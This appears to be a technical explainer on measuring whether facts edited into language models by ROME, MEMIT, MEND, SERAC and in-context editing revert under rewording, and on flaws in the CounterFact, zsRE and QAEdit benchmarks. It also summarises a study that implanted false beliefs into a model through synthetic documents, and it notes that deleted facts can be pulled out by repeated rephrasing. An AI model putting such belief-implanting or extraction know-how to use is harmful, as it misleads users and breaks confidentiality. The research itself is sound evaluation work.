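# Testing whether edited facts revert under paraphrase, question format and sampling

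## What an edited fact is and what counts as reversion

Model editing is a group of methods, called editors, for changing what a language model answers about a single fact while leaving its other behaviour as it was. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Training a large model again to correct a handful of them is slow and expensive, so editors make the correction directly. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates three uses: inserting a fact that the model lacked, modifying one that it had, and erasing one that it should no longer give.

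Reversion is when an edited model goes back to the answer it gave before the edit. The model may give the new answer to the exact sentence used to make the edit, but the old one when the question is reworded. Testing for reversion takes some care because an edited model can also fail in ways unrelated to its old answer, and published success rates usually don't distinguish between these failures.

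### A fact as subject, relation and object

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. For the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the subject is her name, the relation is "mother language" and the object is "French". An edit replaces only the object. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) write this as (s, r, o → o′), where o is the original answer, French, and o′ is the new answer, English.

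The Darrieux edit is the first record in CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compiled from deliberately false statements in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The false answer in this record is English, which a model is unlikely to give unless the edit put it there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, word the prompt as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but the original record, reprinted in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), has "mother tongue". A tester has to note which wording was used, because the edit prompt is the exact wording used to compute the edit. A model edited with one of these sentences and questioned with the other is already being tested on a paraphrase.

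The original answer is the object the model gave before the edit, which may differ from the one in the dataset. If the unedited model said "Italian", a later "French" is a mistake but not a reversion. Darrieux's birthplace is a different fact from her native language, and a native speaker of English can come from France, so saying she was born there is not a reversion either. The direction of the statement also matters. Meng and colleagues found that their editor stored "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both took two edits.

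### From probabilities to an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" is a completion prompt, a statement cut off just before the object. In an invented example, an unedited model might assign "French" a probability of 0.70 here and "English" 0.02, while the edited model might assign them 0.15 and 0.60. The formula that produces these probabilities never yields exactly zero, so the original answer always keeps some probability.

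Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. With the figures above, it gives "English" every time, even though "French" has a probability of 0.15. Sampling the token according to these probabilities would give "French" in about 15 of 100 tries, or more or fewer depending on a setting called temperature.

Most answers are longer than one token. In free generation, the model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the output so far. An answer can start with "English" and continue with "although at home she spoke French", or it can open with a phrase such as "a matter of some interest" and name a language only later. A test that checks only the first token misses both cases. Free generation can use greedy decoding, which is one rule for choosing each token.

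### How the main editors work

The most direct way to edit a fact is fine-tuning, which continues training the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the new answer becomes probable after the edit prompt. Meng and colleagues used a constrained version for comparison, in which training changes only one layer and no weight can change by more than a fixed limit. The limit protects other facts but doesn't train the model on other wordings. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the original on 99.1% of edit prompts but only 48.7% of paraphrases. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes this weakness as overfitting to the single example and notes that it persists even when the weights stay close to their old values.

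Locate-then-edit methods first look for where the model retrieves the fact. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, added noise to the subject's name, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The states just before the answer had a strong effect, and so did the middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work much like a lookup table, where the key is a vector that represents the subject and the value is a vector that carries facts about it.

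Their editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites one entry in that table. The key k is the vector at the last token of "Danielle Darrieux", averaged over a set of texts with short random lead-ins. A search then finds a value v that makes the model answer "English" to the edit prompt. Finally ROME changes one weight matrix W into

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text and limits interference with other entries. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the subject's last token now leads to the new answer. If a question puts the name in a context where its last token produces a key rather different from k, or uses "she" instead of the name, the lookup may miss the new entry, and the model can still reach "French" by the old route.

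ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT was built to edit thousands, and it spreads each change over several middle layers, six in the model GPT-J (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). ROME requires the key to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new entries together (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024). A single MEMIT edit can therefore come out slightly weaker than intended.

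*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects the old entries more strictly. It collects keys from facts that the edit should leave alone, typically 100,000 of them from Wikipedia, in a matrix K₀. It then multiplies the planned change Δ by a projection matrix P for which ΔPK₀ = 0. Because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, the layer returns the same values as before for all those keys, apart from a small numerical tolerance. This guarantee does not cover rewordings of the edited fact.

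A hypernetwork is a network whose output is a change to another network. MEND, the best-known example, starts with the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the direction each weight should move to make the new answer more probable. Small auxiliary networks turn this gradient into a more targeted update. While training these networks, Mitchell and colleagues scored every training edit on a related input, such as a rephrased question, and on an unrelated one. MEND is therefore trained on rewording, unlike ROME, but only on the kinds of rewording in its training data. *HiEdit* (2026) uses a set of such auxiliary networks to edit a model repeatedly over its lifetime.

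Other editors leave the original weights unchanged and add a separate memory. SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), has a list of edits, a classifier that estimates the probability that a question falls under one of them, and a small second model that answers if that probability is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the unedited model answers. If the classifier wrongly scores a question about Darrieux below 0.5, the question will therefore get the original answer, however well the second model has learned to use the edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes GRACE as storing internal vectors for the old knowledge together with weights for the new, and using an added module to change what passes from one layer to the next. Liu and colleagues list WISE with SERAC among the methods that put new knowledge in auxiliary parameters.

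In-context editing, or IKE, changes only the model's input. It puts a prompt before the user's question that states the new fact and gives worked examples. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of example. "Copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply one to a rephrased prompt, and "retain" examples show a similar but unrelated fact staying the same. In *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), the prompt for Darrieux lists invented mother tongues for other people before giving hers as English. In a case from *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt with too few "retain" examples changed a fact that should have stayed the same. The model goes back to "French" as soon as the prompt is removed, so a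 test of an IKE edit has to keep the prompt in place throughout.

### Four outcomes for a test answer

Whatever the editor, an answer to a question about the edited fact falls into one of four classes:

- New answer: "English."
- Original answer: "French."
- Both: "French and English", or "English, although at home she spoke French".
- Neither: "Italian", an evasion, or text that nobody could use.

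The last class, other failure, includes garbled text even when it contains the right word. Meng and colleagues likewise count "baseball baseball baseball baseball" as a failure in their paper on MEMIT, although baseball was the new answer.

Meng and colleagues edited several copies of GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, then prompted them. In the copy edited with KE, an early hypernetwork editor, one prompt produced a sentence about his books on medicine, followed by the word "medicine" over and over. Another prompt produced text saying that Curie discovered polonium, which puts him back in physics. The same edit therefore failed in two unrelated ways, depending on the wording of the prompt.

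*SWEA* (2024) reports similar results for the Darrieux edit, comparing how edited versions of GPT-J continue "Danielle Darrieux was born in". The continuation was "London" after editing with MEMIT, stray characters after ROME, "English English" after fine-tuning and "France" after GRACE. "France" does not count as a reversion here, because the edit did not change her birthplace. At most, it shows that the edit failed to spread to a related fact.

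Answers that name both languages are the hardest to count. "English, not French" mentions the original answer only to reject it, so it belongs with the new answers. Ma and colleagues, who score freely generated text, keep only the first sentence and, when searching for the original answer, discard whatever follows phrases such as "instead of" or "not". Applied literally, this rule misclassifies "not English but French" as a success, because the search for the new answer finds "English" and the search for the original answer stops before "French". The two searches are also independent, so an answer can count as both new and original. In some of their test conditions the two shares add up to more than 100%, so a fair number of answers were counted twice.

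### Why a success rate does not fix the reversion rate

The reversion rate is the share of test answers that give the original answer. The success rate alone barely narrows down the reversion rate. Three hypothetical models, each with 100 answers to questions about edited facts, illustrate this.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer only | 75 | 75 | 63 |
| Original answer only | 2 | 25 | 5 |
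| Both | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Neither | 23 | 0 | 20 |

All three models score 75% when a program searches each answer for the new object. Model A reverts in 2% of answers and model B in 25%. Model C reverts in 5% if only clean returns to the original answer count, and in 17% if every mention of it counts, so a reversion rate is hard to interpret without the counting rule. Ma and colleagues report a real gap similar to the one between models A and B. Two of their conditions, which used different editors and question forms, both had an accuracy of 74.7%, but reversion was 2.2% in one and 20.2% in the other.

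Which column is worse depends on the purpose of the edit. If the edit was meant to replace a former prime minister's name with the current one's, Model B still gives a quarter of its users the old name, in a fluent sentence that looks correct. The edit works for most wordings of the question but not all, so the natural repair is to make it cover more of them, for example by computing it from more varied prompts or, with SERAC, by training a better classifier.

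If the edit was meant to delete a fact, such as a private address, any answer other than the address may be acceptable. Most of model A's 23 other failures are then harmless, and its 2 reversions are the main problem. Ma and colleagues call reversion a risk to confidentiality for this reason. They also conclude from their tests that editing suppresses the original answer without erasing it. This is true by design for SERAC and IKE, which leave the old weights unchanged. Widening the edit would lower the reversion rate, but someone who wants the address can keep rephrasing the question and needs to succeed only once. Deleting the fact therefore requires a method that removes it from the weights, or a filter on the output.

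Garbled answers point to a different fault, damage to the model itself. Fang and colleagues trace it to updates that fit the new facts too closely and shift the model's internal representations. This shift accumulates over many successive edits until the model no longer writes coherent sentences. The remedy is to make fewer edits, change the weights less, or use an editor that better protects the existing weights. A tester who counted garbled answers as reversion would instead look for paraphrases to add to the edit, which would not address the damage.

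## Choosing facts whose original answer the model knew

A model cannot revert to an answer it never gave. If an unedited model names a different language each time someone asks for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, an edit to "English" may fail, but the failure can't be a reversion. Including such facts in a test makes the reversion rate look lower than it is. Suppose a tester edits 200 facts, of which the model knew 114, and later gets the original answer for 20 of the known ones. The reversion rate is 10% across all the facts, but 17.5% across the facts that could revert.

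### The check before editing

Before editing the model, the tester asks it every planned question, with the same wording, format and sampling settings as in the later test, and keeps only the facts for which it reliably gives the original answer. The tester has to choose what counts as reliable, and one workable rule is that the model gives the original answer under greedy decoding and in at least nine of ten sampled answers. A stricter rule selects facts more firmly established in the model, which may be harder to edit, so the tester should report the rule along with the result.

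For the Darrieux edit, the check could come out in several ways:

| Answers from the unedited model | What to do with the fact |
|---|---|
| "French" in every format | Use it in the whole reversion test |
| "French" to open questions but not in multiple choice | Count reversions only for open questions |
| "Italian" every time | Set it aside, or treat "Italian" as the original answer |
| "English" | Leave it out, because the model already gives the new answer |
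| A different language each time | Record it separately: it can show whether the edit worked, but not whether it reverts |

Checking a single format is not enough to show that a model knew the original answer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, put 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 unedited models, then varied the wording, format, context and language. Some correct answers became wrong after these changes. In one case, a model placed the Mexican municipality of Acolman in Pakistan. The researchers also measured how far a model's internal representation of each item shifted between versions. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had first answered correctly, it got 83.8% right on other versions if the representation was stable and 66.3% if it was not. A tester who had checked only the first wording would blame an edit for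 errors that the unedited model also made.

The check also needs a suitable way to recognise the original answer. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions about facts that an edit should leave alone. The questions came from zsRE, a question-answering dataset widely used in editing research. A second language model judged that only about 33% of the model's free answers agreed with the dataset. The researchers also tried two automatic scores. The first required every token of the dataset's answer to be the model's first choice, and only 0.5% of the facts the model knew passed, largely because a chat model can word a correct answer in many ways. The second used teacher forcing, which scores each answer token while feeding the model the correct preceding tokens. It gave 40.6% on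 the facts the model knew and 37.6% on those it didn't, so it barely separates the two groups. Reading the model's own answers for their meaning is slower but avoids both problems.

Some relations are unsuitable because they have several correct objects. A country has diplomatic relations with many others, so a change from one correct answer to another would look like a failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exclude such relations in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They also keep only facts that the model answers correctly before an update, and use exactly the same question before and after.

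### Benchmark facts that the models did not know

The standard benchmarks don't check whether the model knew the original answer, since their compilers chose those answers before anyone chose a model to edit. Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama-2 assigned to the original and new answers as completions of the edit prompt. The original answer was no more probable than the new one in 16.22% of CounterFact items and 43.31% of zsRE items, though their appendix gives 15.08% and 35.65% for the same comparison. Either way, the problem is more than twice as common in zsRE.

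The difference probably comes from how the two datasets choose their new answers. According to *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), the alternative answers in zsRE come from the top predictions of BART, a small language model trained on that dataset, so they are plausible by design. CounterFact uses false answers that start with low scores compared with the true ones.

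A second test measured how often the unedited models produced the original answer. Given only the edit prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat did so for 31.8% of CounterFact items. This understates its knowledge, since a model can continue a bare prompt in many ways. Ma and colleagues therefore added worked examples and an instruction to answer briefly, which raised the figure to 57.0%. With the same additions, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the models used in much of the early editing research, reached 47.9% and 34.5%.

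About 84% of CounterFact items pass the first test, because the original answer only has to rank above one alternative. Only 57% pass the second, where it has to rank above every other possible answer. The second test is the relevant one because reversion depends on what the model actually outputs. Ma and colleagues report reversion rates for the first 2,000 CounterFact records, whether or not the model could recall the facts. The rates for facts the model knew are probably higher.

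### A known answer or a wrong answer

Someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes needs a different check, namely whether the model was wrong in the first place. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that researchers had often skipped this one too. They scored Llama-2-7B on three common datasets before and after editing, with these results (accuracy in %):

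| | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.40 | 37.49 | 61.35 |
| FT-L | 56.30 | 53.82 | 66.70 |
| MEMIT | 97.10 | 95.86 | 94.68 |
| ROME | 97.37 | 96.86 | 95.91 |
| FT-M | 100.00 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| LoRA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

FT-L and FT-M are two ways of fine-tuning a single layer, and LoRA fine-tunes by training small added matrices. The first row gives the unedited model's scores, which are the baseline for the other rows. On WikiBio, FT-L raised the score by only about five points, from 61.35% to about two thirds.

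How much the unedited model seems to know also depends on the scoring rule. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reports that unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% on zsRE with teacher forcing, but 6.6% when it had to write the answer itself. Scores from before and after an edit are therefore comparable only if both use the same rule.

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, from facts they had verified that models got wrong. They collected 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, and removed those with more than one correct object. They turned the rest into questions and asked three models to answer them. Each model got between 12,619 and 14,366 questions wrong, and the benchmark uses about 2,000 of these per model. Every model therefore scores 0% on the main questions before editing.

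On these facts, FT-M corrected only around 60% of Llama-2-7B's answers, although its scores on the older datasets were near-perfect. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the older evaluations are unreliable. But questions the unedited model already answered correctly can't fully explain the gap, because FT-M scored 100% on WikiData-recent and so also correctly answered every question the unedited model had got wrong. The facts, the questions or the scoring must also differ in some other way.

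A fact can pass one of the two checks and fail the other. Asked for a little-known person's birthplace, a model might say Lyon the first time and Lille the next. Both answers are wrong, so the fact qualifies for HalluEditBench, but there is no single original answer for the model to revert to. For CounterFact's deliberately false edits, the best facts for a reversion test are those the model gets right, none of which would qualify for HalluEditBench.

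A test of whether a correction reverts needs facts that pass both checks, where the unedited model gives the same wrong answer every time. Outdated facts are a good source. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model may still name Ilya Sutskever instead of his successor, Jakub Pachocki. The check still has to cover every format, because before any edit, the models that failed the main question sometimes correctly answered another question about the same fact.

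### Popular subjects

The facts a model knows best tend to concern well-known subjects, and edits to these facts seem to hold less well. Ma and colleagues measured popularity in three ways. Frequency is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Connection is the number of links between the subject and other entries in Wikidata. Co-occurrence is the number of two-step paths in Wikidata that join the subject to the object.

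They divided the CounterFact facts into groups by each measure, edited them with ROME and MEMIT, and tested them on the edit prompts and on the benchmark's own rewordings. On the edit prompts, success stayed high and fell only gently as popularity rose. On the reworded prompts, success for popular facts fell below each editor's average by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Frequency | Connection | Co-occurrence |
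|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | about 14 | about 21 | about 9 |
| MEMIT | about 11 | about 13 | about 7 |

These losses of success may be reversions or other failures. The analysis also doesn't separate the facts that the model knew from the rest, so it can't show whether popular facts are harder to edit because the model knew them better. Popularity is in any case a weak guide to what a model knows. Within most relations, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between popularity and recall, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A more direct measure is the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer. In *LMEnt* (2025), a set of small models trained on Wikipedia text with labelled entities, this count predicted recall better than page views did. Few testers can count such passages for a commercial model, but any tester can check recall by asking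 the model the question.

Popularity is more useful for deciding which known facts to test. Subjects in CounterFact and zsRE typically get hundreds to about a thousand page views a month, whereas those in ordinary question-answering datasets more often get 10,000 to 100,000. People ask about popular subjects more often, so a benchmark average probably makes edits look more secure than they would be in use. A tester can correct for this by including popular subjects and reporting their reversion rate separately.

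### How firmly the model held the original answer

Evidence is mixed on whether an edit holds less well when the model gave the original answer a high probability. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in each of three GPT models with four editors. New answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable afterwards, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.64 depending on the model and editor. The original answer's probability before the edit had no significant correlation with the new answer's probability afterwards.

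This doesn't necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues. Ge and colleagues measured success on the statement of the fact itself, where popularity made little difference in Ma and colleagues' tests either. Even if an edit works on that statement, a firmly established original answer could still come back when someone rewords the question.

Prior probability also mattered in a larger and newer model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true. Before fine-tuning, they had the model choose between the true and false versions and recorded the probability of each. The probability of the false version predicted how often the fine-tuned model later sided with it, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The model's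 own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Because the researchers compared only two options, a high probability for one meant a low probability for the other, so the result can't show whether a weak original answer or a plausible new one made the difference.

The least plausible claims also produced the pattern that a reversion test is meant to detect. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

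*LMEnt* comes closest to isolating the effect of the original answer, though only for edits made in the prompt. It gave its model a sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by the start of the same sentence, and counted how often the model answered "Rome". Edits succeeded least often when the subject and the original answer had frequently appeared together in training. Facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training were easier to edit. A reliability check removes many of these facts, so a tester who applies one should expect more failures than on an unfiltered benchmark.

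Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four current Qwen and Gemma models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, on altered facts. They then asked about other, unedited facts that the models had previously answered correctly, and counted any wrong answer as an error. The models made more errors on facts whose answers were popular, meaning that many other facts shared them. A popular answer may therefore be easy to dislodge even if it is hard to replace with a particular new one, and an edit to a popular fact could end in either a reversion or some third answer. To find out whether prior confidence affects reversion, a tester can record the probabilities of the original and new answers before the edit and compare them between the facts that revert and those that don't.

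## What the paraphrase sets in standard benchmarks contain

Once a tester has chosen facts whose original answers the model knew, the next step is to reword the questions about them. Most researchers take the rewordings from a benchmark, usually CounterFact or zsRE. According to *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (2024), nearly every editing method has a score on both. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) added a third set, QAEdit, in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. These are real items from the three:

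| Benchmark | Edit prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native |
| CounterFact | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| zsRE | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? |
| QAEdit | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? |

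### Templates and stray sentences in CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and hand-written sentence templates. Each template belongs to one relation and has a gap for the subject, so "{} is headquartered in" works for every organisation in the dataset. For each fact, they drew one template as the edit prompt and two others as paraphrases. This produced nearly 43,000 paraphrase prompts but far fewer distinct wordings, because the dataset has only about 34 relations and the records within each relation, 645 on average, all draw on the same list of templates.

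Every prompt repeats the subject's name verbatim, so a paraphrase always has "Danielle Darrieux", never "Darrieux", "the actress" or "she". Every prompt is also a completion prompt, with the object last. ParaRel has templates with the object elsewhere, but these don't suit models that write from left to right. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), which uses ParaRel to build a different dataset, discards them for that reason.

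Some paraphrases are nearly identical to the edit prompt. In a simplified version of CounterFact hosted on Hugging Face, the edit prompt for a film is "The original language of The Icelandic Dream was", and one of its two paraphrases only changes "was" to "is".

Other templates stop where the expected answer is not the natural continuation. "Danielle Darrieux, a native" is meant to be followed by a language, but in ordinary English the phrase would normally continue with "of" and a place. A model that writes "a native of Bordeaux" has neither given the new answer nor reverted to the old one.

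In the Hugging Face version, unrelated text also precedes every paraphrase. One of the Darrieux paraphrases follows the sentence about Shayna and Yossel, and the other follows one about an unreleased country album. Elsewhere the text is a page range or a "References" heading, which suggests that it comes from Wikipedia articles. The sample record printed by Meng and colleagues, for Gazi University, has no such text, so a tester has to open the data file to see the full prompts.

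Published descriptions of the paraphrases are not a safe substitute for the dataset itself. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives the Darrieux paraphrase as "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of". That prompt isn't among the paraphrases on Hugging Face, and it asks about the language of her home region, which is a different fact from the edited one. It reads more like one of CounterFact's generation prompts, a separate set that prompts for a fact indirectly.

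The first 19 records also include facts that a reversion test should drop or report separately. In five of them, the subject's name contains the original answer: the Ferrari F40, the Porsche 911, the Apple A5 chip, BBC One and *The Icelandic Dream*. Since every paraphrase repeats the full name, a model can return to the original answer just by copying a word from the prompt. Three more are about a city's twin city, although a city can have several. Another changes the sport of Andreas Ivanschitz from "soccer" to "football", so an answer of "football" is ambiguous.

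### One reworded question in zsRE and QAEdit

zsRE consists of questions, and its paraphrases are questions too. Only about 30% of the dataset originally came with paraphrases, so *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), the first paper to use zsRE for editing, generated them by back-translation. One translation model turned each question into German and another turned it back into English, which gave 25 candidates. A survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), instead describes the paraphrases as human-generated, which may be true of the original 30%.

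A filter then removed every candidate rewording that the unedited model answered differently from the original question. This resembles the check before editing, but it covers only the model used at the time, and it also removes the rewordings most likely to change a model's answer.

Back-translation can produce clumsy questions. In the Panzer 58 item, it changed "commissioned" to "launch" and produced a question about what year a date was. Still, the paraphrases seem barely more difficult than the originals. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on the original questions and 21.3% on the paraphrases. zsRE is well suited to testing robustness only to mild rewording of a question, although *MetaKE* (2026) calls it "particularly suitable" for testing robustness to paraphrase.

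*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, using zsRE questions, and then tested the same facts with completion prompts. In 70% of the cases where the edit had worked on the question, the completion did not give the new answer. Some of these failures may come from mismatched prompts. For example, after an edit that set Martha Neumark's date of birth to "1904", the completion prompt was "Martha Neumark was born on", which is normally followed by a day rather than a year. The 70% is also not a reversion rate, because it includes failures where the model did not return to the original answer.

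QAEdit has 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, including Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question once and checked some of the results by hand. They told it to use a neutral tone and avoid phrases such as "Could you tell me". As a result, the edit may use a real person's question while the test uses a tidier version of it. In practice, the edit prompt is usually the tidier one, because an engineer writes it and users then ask in whatever way occurs to them.

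### A checklist of what a paraphrase can vary

The table lists eight ways two questions about the same fact can differ, and shows whether each benchmark's paraphrases are designed to vary in each way.

| What varies | CounterFact | zsRE | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Syntax | Yes, within the templates | A little | Yes |
| Name of the subject | No | No | No |
| Place of the object | No, always last | No, the answer follows the question | No, the answer follows the question |
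| Statement or question | Rarely | No, always a question | No, always a question |
| Register | No | No | No, neutral by instruction |
| Length | Only through the unrelated text | A little | A little |
| Language | No | No | No |

A few CounterFact templates combine a question with the start of an answer, such as "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is". The model still only has to complete a statement.

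None of the three benchmarks varies the subject's name. This is probably their most serious omission, because using a surname or a pronoun can make ROME's lookup miss the new answer. Ma and colleagues also observe that existing benchmarks mostly make minor changes in wording. When they moved the object away from the end of the sentence, reversion after ROME edits rose from 2.2% to 8.1%.

The language row is the easiest to fill. *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023) used Google Translate to translate zsRE's test questions, including the paraphrases, into ten languages, and added an existing Chinese version. Removing duplicate questions with conflicting answers left 743 of the 1,038 items. Because the translations are automatic, a tester should check that the unedited model gives the original answer in each language before counting reversions in that language.

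### Why one or two paraphrases are too few

If an edited fact holds on 80% of the ways people ask about it, it has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of passing both of CounterFact's paraphrases, assuming they are independent, randomly chosen wordings. It would have only about an 11% chance of passing ten such wordings.

Passing both paraphrases is also weak evidence about any single fact. A fact that holds on only 22% of wordings passes both about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, passing both can't rule out failure on as many as 78% of wordings.

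Reversions are even easier to miss than failures in general, because only some failures are reversions. If a fact reverts on 5% of wordings, a test with two paraphrases will miss them 90% of the time. A tester would need 59 independent wordings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversion.

Testing thousands of facts makes the average more reliable, because chance variation on individual facts largely cancels out. But the average doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A benchmark would average 80% if every edit held on 80% of wordings, and also if 80% of the edits held on every wording and the rest held on none.

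| Result on two independent paraphrases | Every edit holds on 80% of wordings | 80% of edits hold on all wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 64% | 80% |
| Passes one | 32% | 0% |
| Passes neither | 4% | 20% |
| Average score | 80% | 80% |

In the first case every fact needs a broader edit, and in the second a fifth of the facts need a new edit. With two paraphrases per fact, a tester can tell the cases apart by reporting how many facts pass both, one or neither. One paraphrase per fact, as in zsRE and QAEdit, is not enough to distinguish them. Papers usually report only the average, as *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) does for zsRE.

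The calculation also assumes that the two paraphrases are independent. CounterFact's paraphrases for the Apple A5 end in "is developed by" and "was developed by", and an edit that holds on one will almost certainly hold on the other, so the second paraphrase adds little information. For such pairs, the chance that the fact in the first example passes both is closer to 80% than to 64%.

Adding facts to a benchmark does not make up for missing wordings. If every prompt gives the subject's full name, a tester who scores 20,000 facts learns no more about questions that use only a surname than one who scores 200. For the same effort, a tester usually learns more from fewer facts and more wordings. Fourteen independent wordings per fact give a 95% chance of catching a fact that fails on one wording in five, and are enough to cover every row of the checklist.

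### Whether CounterFact is too hard

All of this suggests the benchmarks are too easy, but CounterFact's stray sentences may make it a harder test than ordinary rewording. Yang and colleagues tested six editors on up to three models each and averaged the results. They scored the answers first with teacher forcing, then by letting the model write freely and having a second model judge the answer.

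| Average success (%) | CounterFact | zsRE | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt, teacher forcing | 96.5 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Paraphrase, teacher forcing | 40.5 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Edit prompt, free generation | 55.7 | 43.8 | 38.9 |
| Paraphrase, free generation | 28.3 | 40.0 | 35.1 |

In free generation, switching from the edit prompt to the paraphrase reduced successes by about half on CounterFact, but only by about a tenth on the other two benchmarks. The unrelated text, the awkward templates and the less plausible new answers are all likely causes, but these averages can't show how much each contributes.

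The paraphrases seem to have little effect on unedited models. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the original answer a higher probability than the new one on 77.8% of CounterFact's edit prompts and 75.3% of its paraphrases, according to Meng and colleagues. Many edits, however, don't survive the same rewording and stray text. This is a real weakness, because questions in actual use often follow other text. But few users put a random encyclopedia sentence before a question, so the size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to ordinary rewording.

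A low score on these paraphrases also does not necessarily mean that the edits revert. In Ma and colleagues' tests, ROME reverted on 2.2% of them. MEND reverted on 26.5% and gave the new answer on 9.6%, so most of its failures were not reversions either. CounterFact can therefore overstate how often an edit fails in ordinary use and still miss many reversions that other wordings would reveal. A tester can measure the effect of the stray text by running each paraphrase with and without it on both the unedited and the edited model.

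### Editors that have practised on the test

A paraphrase score is also misleading if the editor was trained on paraphrases from the same source as the test paraphrases. Benchmarks normally use different facts for training and testing, but the same wordings can appear in both. An editor trained on CounterFact may have had no training examples about Gazi University, but many that use "{} is headquartered in" with other organisations. zsRE has the same problem, because the training and test files published by the Bau Lab (2022), the group behind ROME, are both drawn from the same question dataset.

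Meng and colleagues measured the effect of such training by testing the hypernetwork editors MEND and KE on GPT-2 XL, first as trained on general Wikipedia text and then after training on 10,000 CounterFact records. The success rates below are pairwise scores, meaning the share of cases in which the right answer is more probable than the wrong one. The neighbouring facts concern other subjects, such as another native speaker of French, and should not change.

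| Editor and training data | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbouring facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, general text | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, CounterFact | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| KE, general text | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| KE, CounterFact | 95.8 | 6.9 |

The training made the paraphrase scores nearly perfect, but the edits also changed almost all the neighbouring facts. After an edit that made Darrieux an English speaker, the model would mostly describe other French speakers as English speakers too. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiar templates and part from edits that spread too widely. A tester could not detect either problem from the paraphrase scores alone.

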